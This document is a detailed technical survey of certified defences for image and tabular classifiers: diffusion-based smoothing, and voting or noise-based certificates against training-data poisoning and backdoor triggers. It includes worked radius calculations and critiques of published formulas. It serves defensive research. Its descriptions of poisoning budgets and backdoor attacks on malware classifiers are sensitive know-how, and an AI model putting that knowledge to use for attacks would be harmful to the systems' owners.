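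Ordinary classifiers perform badly on noisy images, so Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they can also clean a noisy image before it reaches the classifier. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and neither has to be robust on its own. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of test images on ImageNet, a thousand-class photograph dataset, and about 65% on CIFAR-10.

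Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation required. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods. The paper reports that this method outperforms the earlier methods it was compared with on CIFAR-10, but the diffusion methods still do better on ImageNet.

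*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines smoothing with Lipschitz layers in a method called HyCAS. It reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. Some of its other figures are harder to interpret, such as 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. By the standard formula, a radius of eight standard deviations requires p to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. No feasible number of samples could establish that, so those certificates must depend on something beyond ordinary smoothing.

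### Smoothing and the ℓ∞ distance

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 distance. For an image with d values, the usual conversion turns an ℓ2 radius of R into an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The divisor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and 388 for ImageNet images of the usual size. Certifying an ImageNet prediction at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with p = 0.99 would take noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation needed is 0.75 at 8/255 and 0.19 at 2/255, and the lower level leaves much of the image recognisable.

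Choosing a different kind of noise doesn't remove the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick, Manoj and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound for any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every classifier. For a fixed radius and a fixed lead over the second-placed class, the average squared noise must grow at least in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels. The typical noise per pixel therefore grows at least as fast as √d, the same rate as with Gaussian noise.

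The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every classifier, so a method that uses extra knowledge about the classifier could do better. More noise per pixel also doesn't always reduce the usable information. Doubling an image's width and height doubles the noise required, but averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves it again, so a larger image that shows nothing new is no harder to classify.

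Converting the main results to the ℓ∞ distance makes them easier to compare. The table also includes AOL, a deterministic Lipschitz network. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a newer network of this kind, reports that AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255.

| Method and dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Published budget | ℓ∞ change covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
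| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10 | deterministic | 65.1% | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2/255 |
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | deterministic | 40.4% | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8/255 |
| AOL, CIFAR-10 | deterministic | 49.0% | ℓ2 0.42 | 1.9/255 |
| Diffusion smoothing, CIFAR-10 | probabilistic | about 65% | ℓ2 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| HyCAS, CIFAR-10 | probabilistic | 44.3% | ℓ2 0.75 | 3.4/255 |
| Diffusion smoothing, ImageNet | probabilistic | 71% | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.33/255 |
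| HyCAS, ImageNet | probabilistic | 32.7% | ℓ2 1.5 | 0.98/255 |

Results share a threat model only if they use the same dataset and published budget. The last column allows a fair comparison in one direction, since a proof for the larger ℓ2 set also covers the ℓ∞ set inside it. By that measure, diffusion smoothing matches the best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certificate also covers changes that AD-CERT's doesn't, such as a change of almost 0.5 to a single pixel. But it uses a much larger classifier pretrained on other images, so the tie is weak evidence about which method of proof is better.

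Deterministic methods certify higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Diffusion smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the same perturbations, and its certified accuracy is already down to about 35% at a radius of 1, below SortNet's 40.4% at 8/255.

Smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. De Palma's deterministic method reached 14.1% at ℓ∞ 1/255, on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. HyCAS reports more than twice that on ImageNet for almost the same change per pixel. The comparison is rough because the image sizes differ, but the gap is large.

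## Deterministic certificates from separate training sets and a vote

Parameter bounds widen during training because the certifier has to track the effect of poisoned data through every update. Voting methods avoid this by training many models on different parts of the data, so that most models never see any given poisoned sample. The defender then calculates how many models an attacker would have to corrupt to change the majority vote. Rose and Oprea call voting the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. The certificates are deterministic if the models are trained on fixed parts of the data and probabilistic if they are trained on random samples.

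### Counting the votes an attacker can change

The standard deterministic method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and is usually called DPA. It has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a sample into a number, assigns each training sample to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
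2. The defender trains one model on each part.
3. All k models classify the test input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

Inserting or deleting a training sample changes only one part, so it can change only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winner to a rival, which reduces the winner's lead by two. Let the winning class c have n_c votes and a rival class c′ have n_c′. After r insertions or deletions, the winner still has at least n_c − r votes and the rival has at most n_c′ + r. The prediction therefore stays the same if

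n_c − r ≥ n_c′ + r + t

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the rival. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = (n_c − n_c′ − t) / 2, rounded down

With several rivals, the radius is the smallest value this formula gives for any of them.

Suppose 50 models vote 36 to 10, with the other four votes scattered, and ties go to the leader. The lead is 26, so the radius is 13. Thirteen insertions or deletions can bring the vote to 23 to 23, which the leader wins on the tie rule. If ties went to the rival, the radius would be 12.

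Replacing a sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion. The old and new samples may belong to different parts, so one replacement can change two models. The same vote therefore certifies only six replacements, since a seventh could change 14 models. Levine and Feizi's hash uses only the pixels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and flipping its label can change only one model. The vote therefore withstands 13 flips.

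The proof assumes that the attacker completely controls every model whose data has changed, so it needs no limit on the size of a change. An inserted image can have any content and still affect only one vote. Abstract Gradient Training, by contrast, has to clip gradients before it can allow arbitrary samples. DPA's certificate also doesn't depend on the number of training steps. However, DPA certifies nothing against an attacker who can make a tiny change to every sample, because those changes reach all k models. FullCert covers that kind of attack.

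### Why the vote involves no chance

The proof requires a model to stay exactly the same if nothing in its part changes. If the defender assigned samples to parts by their position in a file, deleting the first one could move all the others to different parts and so change every model. The hash avoids this because it depends only on the sample itself.

Ordinary training also depends on the order of the data and on random numbers. Levine and Feizi sort the samples within each part before training and fix the random seed. They use each part's number as the seed for its model, which gave slightly higher accuracy in most of their experiments than using one seed for every model.

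After training, computing a certificate only requires counting votes. The defender can certify any number of predictions with the same models without increasing the probability that a certificate is wrong.

### Accuracy and the number of parts

More parts allow larger certificates, since k models can never give a radius above k/2. But each model then has less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, repeated the DPA experiments on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Certified accuracy here is for insertions and deletions:

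| Dataset and parts | Average images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified, 10 changes | Certified, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 784 | 74.5% | 88.8% | 74.2% | about 50% |
| GTSRB, 100 | 392 | 34.7% | 55.6% | 38.2% | 22.8% |

The figure of about 50% comes from Levine and Feizi's original run.

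Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into 250 parts works less well than 50 against ten changes but much better against twenty. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble's accuracy is 44.5% even without an attack. On GTSRB, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 100 lowers every figure, probably because each model then has only about nine images per class.

Ten changes are 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so these attacks are small. But the models train from scratch on colour photographs for a normal number of passes, which no parameter-bound method described earlier has achieved.

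Wang and colleagues also computed certified accuracy for an attacker who must use one poisoned dataset for the whole test set instead of a different one for each image. With 50 parts and a single insertion or deletion, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.9% to 68.8%. The difference could be larger for bigger attacks, but they give no comparison for those.

### Getting more from the votes

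DPA calculates its radius by assuming that every poisoned sample takes a vote from the leading class. In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues arrange the data so that the attacker can't always do this. They divide it into kd small pieces and train kd models, each on d of them. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data on average, but each sample is used to train d models.

For example, with k = 50 and d = 4, there are 200 pieces and 200 models, and a poisoned sample affects the four models that use its piece. If all four vote for the leader, the attack can reduce the lead by up to eight votes. If one already votes for the runner-up and the other three vote for the leader, the attack can reduce it by at most six. Switching a model's vote from a third class to the runner-up reduces the lead by one. The attacker can choose which piece to poison, but not which models use it. To certify r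 changes, the defender therefore adds up the r largest reductions that any pieces allow.

With d = 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts rose from 46.4% to 50.3% against ten changes. On GTSRB with 100 parts, it rose from 30.2% to 35.0% against 15 changes. These were the largest gains on the two datasets, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. But CIFAR-10 required 1,600 models instead of 50, and GTSRB required 3,200 instead of 100. Smaller values of d gave smaller gains and occasionally slight losses.

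*Run-Off Election* (2023) uses the same models as DPA but adds a second round of voting between the two classes with the most votes. Each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that first chose a third class still affect the result. Suppose that at least 40 of the 50 models in the example score the leader above any given rival. The leader then wins the second round by at least 40 to 10, and the radius rises from 13 to 15. The certificate also has to show that the leader reaches the second round. The leader does so here because after 15 changes it still has at least 21 first-round votes, and the remaining 29 are too few for two rivals to overtake it.

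*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends deterministic certificates to graphs. It describes its certified defence as the first for graph neural networks with deterministic guarantees against arbitrary changes to links, nodes and node features.

### Learning from fewer labels

Better voting rules may not improve these certificates much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if a learner needs n clean samples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N samples can tolerate a number of poisoned samples proportional to N/n. DPA can reach this rate by giving each model about n samples, which allows N/n models. If the conjecture is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation with the most data-efficient learner available are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

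Levine and Feizi's method for label flips, SS-DPA, shows how much the choice of learning method matters. If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can safely share features learned from the whole unlabelled training set. Each model then learns from the labels in its own part. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, each model has 50 labelled images. Its accuracy is 23% if it learns from those images alone and 76% with the shared features. The ensemble is 89% accurate, and at least half of the test images are certified against 392 flipped labels. The result depends on clean images, because an attacker who could alter them might corrupt the shared features and so affect every model.

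The same idea works even better on the handwritten ones and sevens that FullCert used. Levine and Feizi divided the images into two clusters without using their labels and gave each model a single labelled example. The ensemble is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction is certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The method uses labels only to match each cluster to a digit, so it needs hardly any reliable ones. This result is little evidence of how the method would perform on harder tasks, where classes don't form such clear clusters.

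### When the test input carries a trigger

DPA's certificate applies to a fixed test input. If that input contains a backdoor trigger, the certificate proves that an ensemble trained on clean data would classify it the same way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says that DPA therefore also protects against backdoor attacks, assuming that the trigger can't fool a model trained on clean data.

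Hammoudeh and Lowd removed this assumption for attacks that alter a few features. Their method, Feature Partition Aggregation, divides the features among the models, so each model trains on some of the features of every training sample. An attacker who alters one feature, in the training data, the test input or both, affects only the model that uses it. By the same counting argument as before, a vote of 36 to 10 is safe against changes to any 13 features.

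Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) note in *PECAN* that their method doesn't cover changed labels or inserted and deleted samples, and that it suits tabular data better than images. To handle the large patches in their tests, they had to divide the images so finely that each model saw only four pixels in one task and 14 in another, and the ensemble abstained on every input.

### PECAN: certifying each voter

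PECAN adds an inference-time certifier to DPA. After training one model on each part, it checks whether each model's prediction stays the same for every permitted change to the test input. The ensemble's prediction is still the class with the most votes, but for the certificate, PECAN treats any model that fails the check as an abstention. Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winner, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. The attacker might turn every abstaining model towards the runner-up by changing the test input alone. The radius is therefore

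r = (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2, rounded down

In the example with 50 models, suppose the certifier succeeds on 30 of the leader's 36 votes, 8 of the runner-up's 10 and 2 of the other 4. The remaining ten models count as abstentions, and the radius falls from 13 to (30 − 8 − 10)/2 = 6. The certificate covers six insertions or deletions together with any permitted change to the test input. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no certificate even for clean training data.

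The published formula can give too large a radius when there are more than two classes, because the runner-up is chosen by total votes and a third class might have more certified votes. Suppose the leader has 31 votes, all certified, the runner-up has 10 with only 2 certified, and a third class has 9, all certified. The formula gives (31 − 2 − 8)/2, which rounds down to 10. But if the attacker poisons eight of the leader's models and makes them and the eight abstaining models vote for the third class, that class wins by 25 votes to 23. Zhang and colleagues claim in their proof that no other class can do better than the runner-up, which is false here. Using the largest number of certified votes for any rival would correct the formula and give a radius of 7. Two-class tasks aren't affected, but some of the certified radii for ten-class tasks may be slightly too large.

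### PECAN's results

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files and 2,351 features per file. They mainly compared it with BagFlip, a probabilistic method, in a setting where the attacker can change one feature of the test input. When both methods used the same fully connected networks, PECAN had higher certified accuracy on all three datasets. When BagFlip used its original convolutional network on MNIST, it certified some predictions with 0.98% to 1.63% of the training set modified, a range in which PECAN certified none.

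PECAN also certified predictions against ℓ∞ changes to the test image of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with results similar to those for a single changed feature. The MNIST limit is 1,000 times FullCert's. But the certificates cover few poisoned samples: with 100 models on CIFAR-10, at most 50 insertions or deletions, which is 25 replaced images, or 0.05% of the training set.

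They also ran actual backdoor attacks. On EMBER, the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training files and then altered three features of each malware file in the test set to make it look harmless. CROWN-IBP in the table is a single network with an inference-time certifier, trained on the poisoned data:

| Defence | Altered malware: correct | Altered malware: wrong | Altered malware: abstained | Clean files: correct |
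|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 67.2% | – | 98.4% |
| DPA | 41.9% | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.9% | 6.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Feature partition | 34.3% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| PECAN | 29.5% | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues call the share of wrong answers the "attack success rate", but it seems to include every wrong answer the defence did not withhold, since the three columns for altered malware add up to 100%. This makes PECAN's result look worse than it is, because the 2.2% of answers that were wrong are ordinary mistakes. The attack is within the certified threat model, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same wrong answers for the unaltered files.

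DPA's certificates likewise rule out poisoning as the cause of its 33.9%, because an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes on the same altered files. Here too, some of the mistakes are ordinary errors, but the much lower figures for the methods that certify the test input suggest that the alterations often cause mistakes even without poisoned training data. The assumption that lets DPA cover backdoor attacks seems to fail on this task.

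PECAN's main weakness is that it often abstains. It abstained on 56% of clean files, so a company would need another way to check more than half of its ordinary files. The feature partition did better than PECAN on this attack, which always used the same three features. When the attacker used three different triggers, the feature partition's accuracy on altered malware fell to 13%, while PECAN's was 37%.

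In another test, the attacker added small patches to 0.2% of the training images. On two classes from CIFAR-10, the share of patched test images misclassified fell from 95.5% without a defence to 0.9% with PECAN, which abstained on about 77% of them. On MNIST, it fell from 84.9% to 0.5%, but Zhang and colleagues' setting for MNIST made PECAN identical to DPA, so that result is no evidence that the added certifier helps.

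### Which method was first

FullCert was not the first deterministic method to certify training and inference together, although Lorenz and colleagues presented it in June 2024 as the first end-to-end certifier with deterministic bounds. Zhang and colleagues posted PECAN in January 2023, with a guarantee of the same form as FullCert's end-to-end condition and a proof that involves no sampling. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, also from 2023, gives a deterministic certificate for joint changes to a limited set of features.

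The claim makes more sense if it refers to bounding the training computation itself. PECAN treats each training run as a black box and certifies an ensemble designed for the purpose. FullCert follows the updates of a single network and can cover small changes to every training sample, which a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data cannot do. Sosnin and colleagues dispute even this narrower claim, saying they presented preliminary versions of Abstract Gradient Training before Lorenz and colleagues' work. Their 2024 paper includes certificates against backdoors.

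### What the ensemble costs

The main drawback is usually the accuracy lost by training each model on a small dataset. Training time may not increase much, because each model has so little data. Levine and Feizi's 50 CIFAR-10 models took about a minute and a half each on one graphics processor, or 75 minutes in total, and the defender can train them in parallel. At the same speed, the 1,600 models for Finite Aggregation would take about 40 hours on one processor.

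The defender also has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction, and PECAN adds a certification problem for each model. Zhang and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN took 42 minutes to certify one small photograph from the TinyImageNet dataset for 100 ResNet models. Their experiments mostly use a faster, less precise certifier and simple networks.

The certificate applies only to the ensemble's vote. It does not cover any single member, which one poisoned sample might control completely, or a network the defender has already trained on all the data. To certify one existing model and its training procedure, a defender has to use parameter bounds or an exact method.

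The two approaches can also be combined, and Sosnin and colleagues describe their bounds as complementary to voting. DPA counts a model's vote as lost as soon as one sample in its part of the training data changes, but a bound on that model's training might show that changing its vote takes at least three poisoned samples. The ensemble's radius could then grow without any more models. The 2026 paper by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues that introduced ScaLabelCert already includes exact certificates for partition ensembles against flipped labels.

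## Certificates from random noise and resampling

A defender can also choose the training sets for a vote at random instead of fixing them with a hash. The defender adds random noise to the training data or randomly picks a small part of it, trains a model on the result, and uses that model to classify the test input. The defender repeats this many times and outputs the most common prediction. This is the randomized smoothing described earlier, applied to the whole training set instead of a test image.

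The proof depends on how much two probability distributions overlap. Suppose two training sets differ only in one label, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the defender flips every label with probability 0.4 before training. That label is then 1 with probability 0.4 in the first set and 0.6 in the second. The other labels have the same distribution in both. The two distributions over noised datasets therefore overlap by 80%, so any procedure that trains on the noised data can give different results in at most 20% of draws.

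The non-overlapping share, t, is known as the total variation distance. An attack that replaces one dataset with the other can take at most t from the winner's share of the vote and add at most t to a rival's, so the prediction stays the same if the winner's lead exceeds 2t, which is 0.4 here. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this principle: the larger the winner's majority, the further apart the two distributions can be without changing the result.

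More noise increases the overlap but produces worse models. If the defender flipped labels with probability 0.5, the distributions would overlap completely, and the models would learn nothing.

### Bagging, with numbers

Bagging uses resampling instead of added noise. The defender draws k training samples at random with replacement, trains a model on this "bag", and repeats this for many bags. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved a certificate for bagging that holds for any learning algorithm.

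Take the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, with 13,007 training images, and suppose an attacker has replaced 65 of them, or 0.5%. With bags of 100, the probability that a bag contains no poisoned image is

(1 − 65/13,007)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The other 39% of bags contain at least one. In the worst case, all the models trained on those bags switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up. So t is 0.394, and the certificate holds if the winner leads by more than 0.79. With two classes, that means winning about 90% of the vote.

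Jia and colleagues use a more exact argument based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test for telling two distributions apart. For r replaced samples out of n, their condition works out as

lead > 2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)^k)

apart from a negligible rounding term. This gives the same 0.79, so the simple argument loses nothing against replacement. The exact argument adds a proof that the threshold can't be lowered without knowing more about the learning algorithm. For any larger number of poisoned samples, some algorithm has the same vote shares and yet loses the vote or ties.

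The threshold is lower if the attacker can only delete or only insert samples. After 65 deletions, a lead of 0.39 is enough, because deletion removes the bags that contained the deleted samples but adds no new bags that could vote for the rival. After 65 insertions, the required lead is 0.65.

Smaller bags are more likely to be clean, but they give each model less training data. For MNIST ones and sevens, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on bags of 50 images and certified 96.95% of test images against 50 poisoned samples. For all ten digits, with bags of 100 from a training set of 60,000, certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 poisoned samples. Natural photographs need more data per model, so their default for CIFAR-10 was bags of 500. Starting from a network pretrained on other images allowed bags of 100 and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably, but the certificate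 then holds only if the pretrained network is clean.

### Where the chance of error comes in

The theorem concerns the vote over every possible bag. The example has 13,007¹⁰⁰ possible bags, too many to train a model on each, so the defender trains perhaps 1,000 models and estimates the vote shares from them. This estimate is the only source of the certificate's error probability, because the defender calculates the rest of the certificate directly from bounds on the shares.

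Suppose all 1,000 models agree. The winner's true share might still be below 100%. If it were p, unanimity would have probability p¹⁰⁰⁰, so the defender finds the p for which this equals the permitted error. For an error of 0.001,

0.001^(1/1000) = 0.993

The defender therefore knows only that the true share is above 0.993, and even this holds except with probability 0.001.

That figure covers one prediction. Among 10,000 test images, an error probability of 0.001 each would allow up to ten false limits on average. Because all the predictions use the same 1,000 models, one unlucky set of bags could also affect many of them at once. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 certificates are valid, Jia and colleagues divide the error probability among the images, which leaves 0.0000001 for each. This works even when the predictions share models, because the probability of any failure can't exceed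 the sum of the individual probabilities. The limit for a unanimous vote then falls from 0.993 to 0.984. They also divide the error probability among the classes, so with ten classes the limit is 0.991 for a single image and 0.982 for all 10,000 together.

Their printed formula for the runner-up's upper limit seems to have a small error. It gives zero for a class with no votes, but a class that gets no votes from 1,000 models could still have a true share of nearly 1%. If their code uses the same formula, some of the certified radii will be slightly too large.

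The next table shows how sampling affects the number of replaced images that a vote can tolerate. It uses the same 13,007 images, two classes and 1,000 bags of 100:

| Votes for the winner | If the true share were known | Error of 0.001 for one prediction | Error of 0.001 for 10,000 predictions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 88 | 85 |
| 900 | 66 | 59 | 54 |
| 600 | 13 | 6 | 2 |

When the vote is unanimous, the defender can get close to certainty with very little loss of radius. Dividing the permitted error by 10,000 lowers the radius by only three images, and training 2.3 times as many models would restore the original limit of 0.993. Full certainty is infeasible because the defender would have to train on every possible bag.

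Sampling error reduces the certified radius much more when the vote is close. At 600 votes to 400, the uncertainty about the true share is a large part of the winner's lead, and joint coverage cuts the radius from 13 to 2. If the winner gets fewer than about 583 votes, joint coverage allows no certificate and the algorithm abstains. Adding models helps slowly, because halving the uncertainty takes four times as many.

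### Noise on every training image

Bagging treats a poisoned sample as fully under the attacker's control. If the attacker can make only small changes, noise can hide them. In Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training sample before training each model. The whole training set then acts as one long input, and the certificate resembles the one for noisy test images. Let p_A be the lower limit on the winner's share and p_B the upper limit on the runner-up's. If the attacker changes the training images by δ₁, …, δ_r, the prediction stays the same when

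√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of a change. The budget therefore covers all the changes together. If the attacker adds the same pattern to four times as many images, the largest certified pattern is half the size.

The number of models limits this radius. With 1,000 unanimous models, an error of 0.001 and σ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.49. So for a pattern of size 0.1, the certificate can cover at most 24 images, however good the models are. This limit is probably why certified accuracy in Weber and colleagues' plots drops abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius.

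RAB's guarantee compares models trained on the poisoned images with models trained on clean versions of the same images. Both training sets keep the attacker's labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover flipped labels. The models are also compared on the same test input, including the trigger, so a trigger that fools a model trained on clean data still works, as with DPA.

Models trained on noisy images performed poorly on clean test images. Adding fresh random noise to the test image would weaken the bound, so Weber and colleagues give each model one fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of the model's file, and add it to every test image the model classifies. The proof still applies because the pattern depends only on the trained model. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

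They tested RAB by fine-tuning pretrained networks on small samples: 0.1% of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (60 and 50 images), and 1% for ImageNette. They trained 1,000 models for each of the first two datasets and 200 for ImageNette. With a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean images: ordinary model / RAB | Triggered images: correct with RAB | Triggered images: certified |
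|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% / 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% / 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% / 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The last two columns cover only the test images on which the attack fooled the ordinary model, so they are not comparable with certified accuracy over a whole test set, which would usually be higher. RAB loses little ordinary accuracy, but a defence without guarantees can do better against a particular attack. On MNIST, a method that removes suspicious clusters of training samples got 64.3% of the triggered images right.

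### Combining small bags with noise

RAB includes every poisoned sample in every training set, so the noise has to mask the effect of all of them at once. Bagging trains each model on a random subset that leaves most of them out, but its certificate counts any model trained on even one poisoned sample as compromised. A defender can combine the two, so that most subsets contain no poisoned samples and noise masks the effect of the few that appear in the rest.

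BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022 before developing PECAN, certifies models against ℓ0 attacks, in which the attacker changes a limited number of features. It draws a bag of training examples and then, with a fixed probability, replaces each feature and label with a random value. The certificate can also cover changed features in the test input.

Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip offers nothing beyond plain bagging against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, because a faint change to every pixel counts as a change to every feature. They also note that it uses the same noise for features and labels, with the same number of possible values for both, so with black-and-white pixels it can cover flipped labels only in two-class tasks.

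Rose and Oprea's framework removes both limits and covers all four budgets in their threat model. The defender can combine subsampling with Gaussian, Laplace, uniform or flipping noise on the features, flips on the labels, and noise on the test input. Earlier methods needed a new proof for each combination, but this framework bounds the effect of each part separately and then combines the bounds using general rules.

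The main step is to sort the bags by how many poisoned samples they contain. In the example with 65 poisoned images and bags of 100, 61% of bags contain none, 30% contain one, 8% contain two and 1% contain more. Suppose the attacker can change each poisoned image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a bag with s poisoned images, the share of draws that fail to overlap is at most

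2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Averaging this over the bags gives t. With σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Largest change to each poisoned image (ℓ2) | Non-overlap when a bag contains one poisoned image | Lead needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.76 |
| unlimited | 100% | 0.79 |

At a budget of 2, the noise hides almost nothing, and the required lead is nearly the same as for plain bagging. On MNIST with the same noise level, Rose and Oprea found that their certified radius was much larger than bagging's at a budget of 1 but almost equal to it at 2.

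The overlap alone gives a loose bound when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger of ℓ2 size 1 to the test image, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the wrong classes have at most 0.007 of the vote. Here t is 0.68, so the overlap argument allows their share to rise to 0.69, and the certificate fails. Rose and Oprea therefore use a family of distances called hockey-stick divergences. For a multiplier β, the divergence H is the largest possible value, over all outcomes, of

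(probability after the attack) − β × (probability before it)

The wrong classes' share after the attack is then at most β × 0.007 + H. Setting β to 1 reproduces the overlap argument. Setting it to 19 gives a limit of about 0.13 + 0.19 = 0.32, which is below one half, so the certificate holds. The defender can use whichever β gives the lowest limit.

For noise on a single input, the best choice of β recovers the optimal certificate. The framework also matches BagFlip's certificates for BagFlip's noise and Jia and colleagues' certificates for replaced samples.

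The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with an error of 0.001. In the backdoor tests, the attacker could change the poisoned training images and the test image by up to 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On ones and sevens, RAB certified nothing useful once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.5% of the training set, while the combined method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% poisoned. This clearly improves on RAB, but a classifier that always gives the same answer would reach about 50% on this task.

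The size of the bags accounts for most of the gain over RAB. Poisoning 2% of 13,007 images changes 260 of them, and the combined ℓ2 change grows with the square root of the number poisoned. That square root is about 16 for all 260, but about 1.4 for a bag of 100, which contains two poisoned images on average. RAB would therefore need roughly eleven times as much noise to hide the same attack, which would make the images unrecognisable.

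Plain bagging always had higher accuracy than the combined method when there was no poisoning, because noise makes the images harder to learn from. When the attacker could change both features and labels, the combined method beat bagging only on the two-class tasks. For telling ones from sevens, heavy noise extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, randomly flipping labels damaged the models too much. Rose and Oprea say that they don't yet understand how best to balance smaller bags against more noise.

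The type of noise mattered less, though Gaussian noise was usually best. Uniform noise was competitive only when an ℓ1 budget limited the sum of the pixel changes and the attacker poisoned less than 1.2% of the data. Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian for ℓ1 attacks that poisoned 1.5% or more.

### Smoothing without sampling

A smoothed vote is defined by random noise, but the defender doesn't always have to sample it. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this for linear models and flipped labels. Their classifier starts from features that a separate network has already computed, and fits the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by least squares. The score for a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

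α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α_n y_n

and the prediction is class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights α depend only on the features, so flipping labels doesn't change them.

The smoothed classifier is the majority vote over all the ways of flipping each label independently with probability q. The score is therefore a sum of independent random terms, and a standard formula, the Chernoff bound, limits how often it can fall on the wrong side of one half. This gives a lower limit p on the winner's share without training a single extra model. The number of flipped labels that the certificate covers is

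ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))), rounded down

The bound on p isn't exact, so the method may certify fewer flips than it could with an exact bound. But the method involves no sampling, so the certificate is deterministic even though the classifier is defined in terms of random noise.

Sampling can also limit how many flips the formula certifies. With q = 0.1, certifying 100 flips requires the losing class's share of the vote to be below about 10⁻¹⁵³. No feasible number of samples could establish that, and 1,000 unanimous models would certify only one flip. The Chernoff bound can reach such tiny values because it is calculated directly, without sampling, though Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision software to compute it. They also give a tighter but slower formula that certifies about twice as many flips for the same p.

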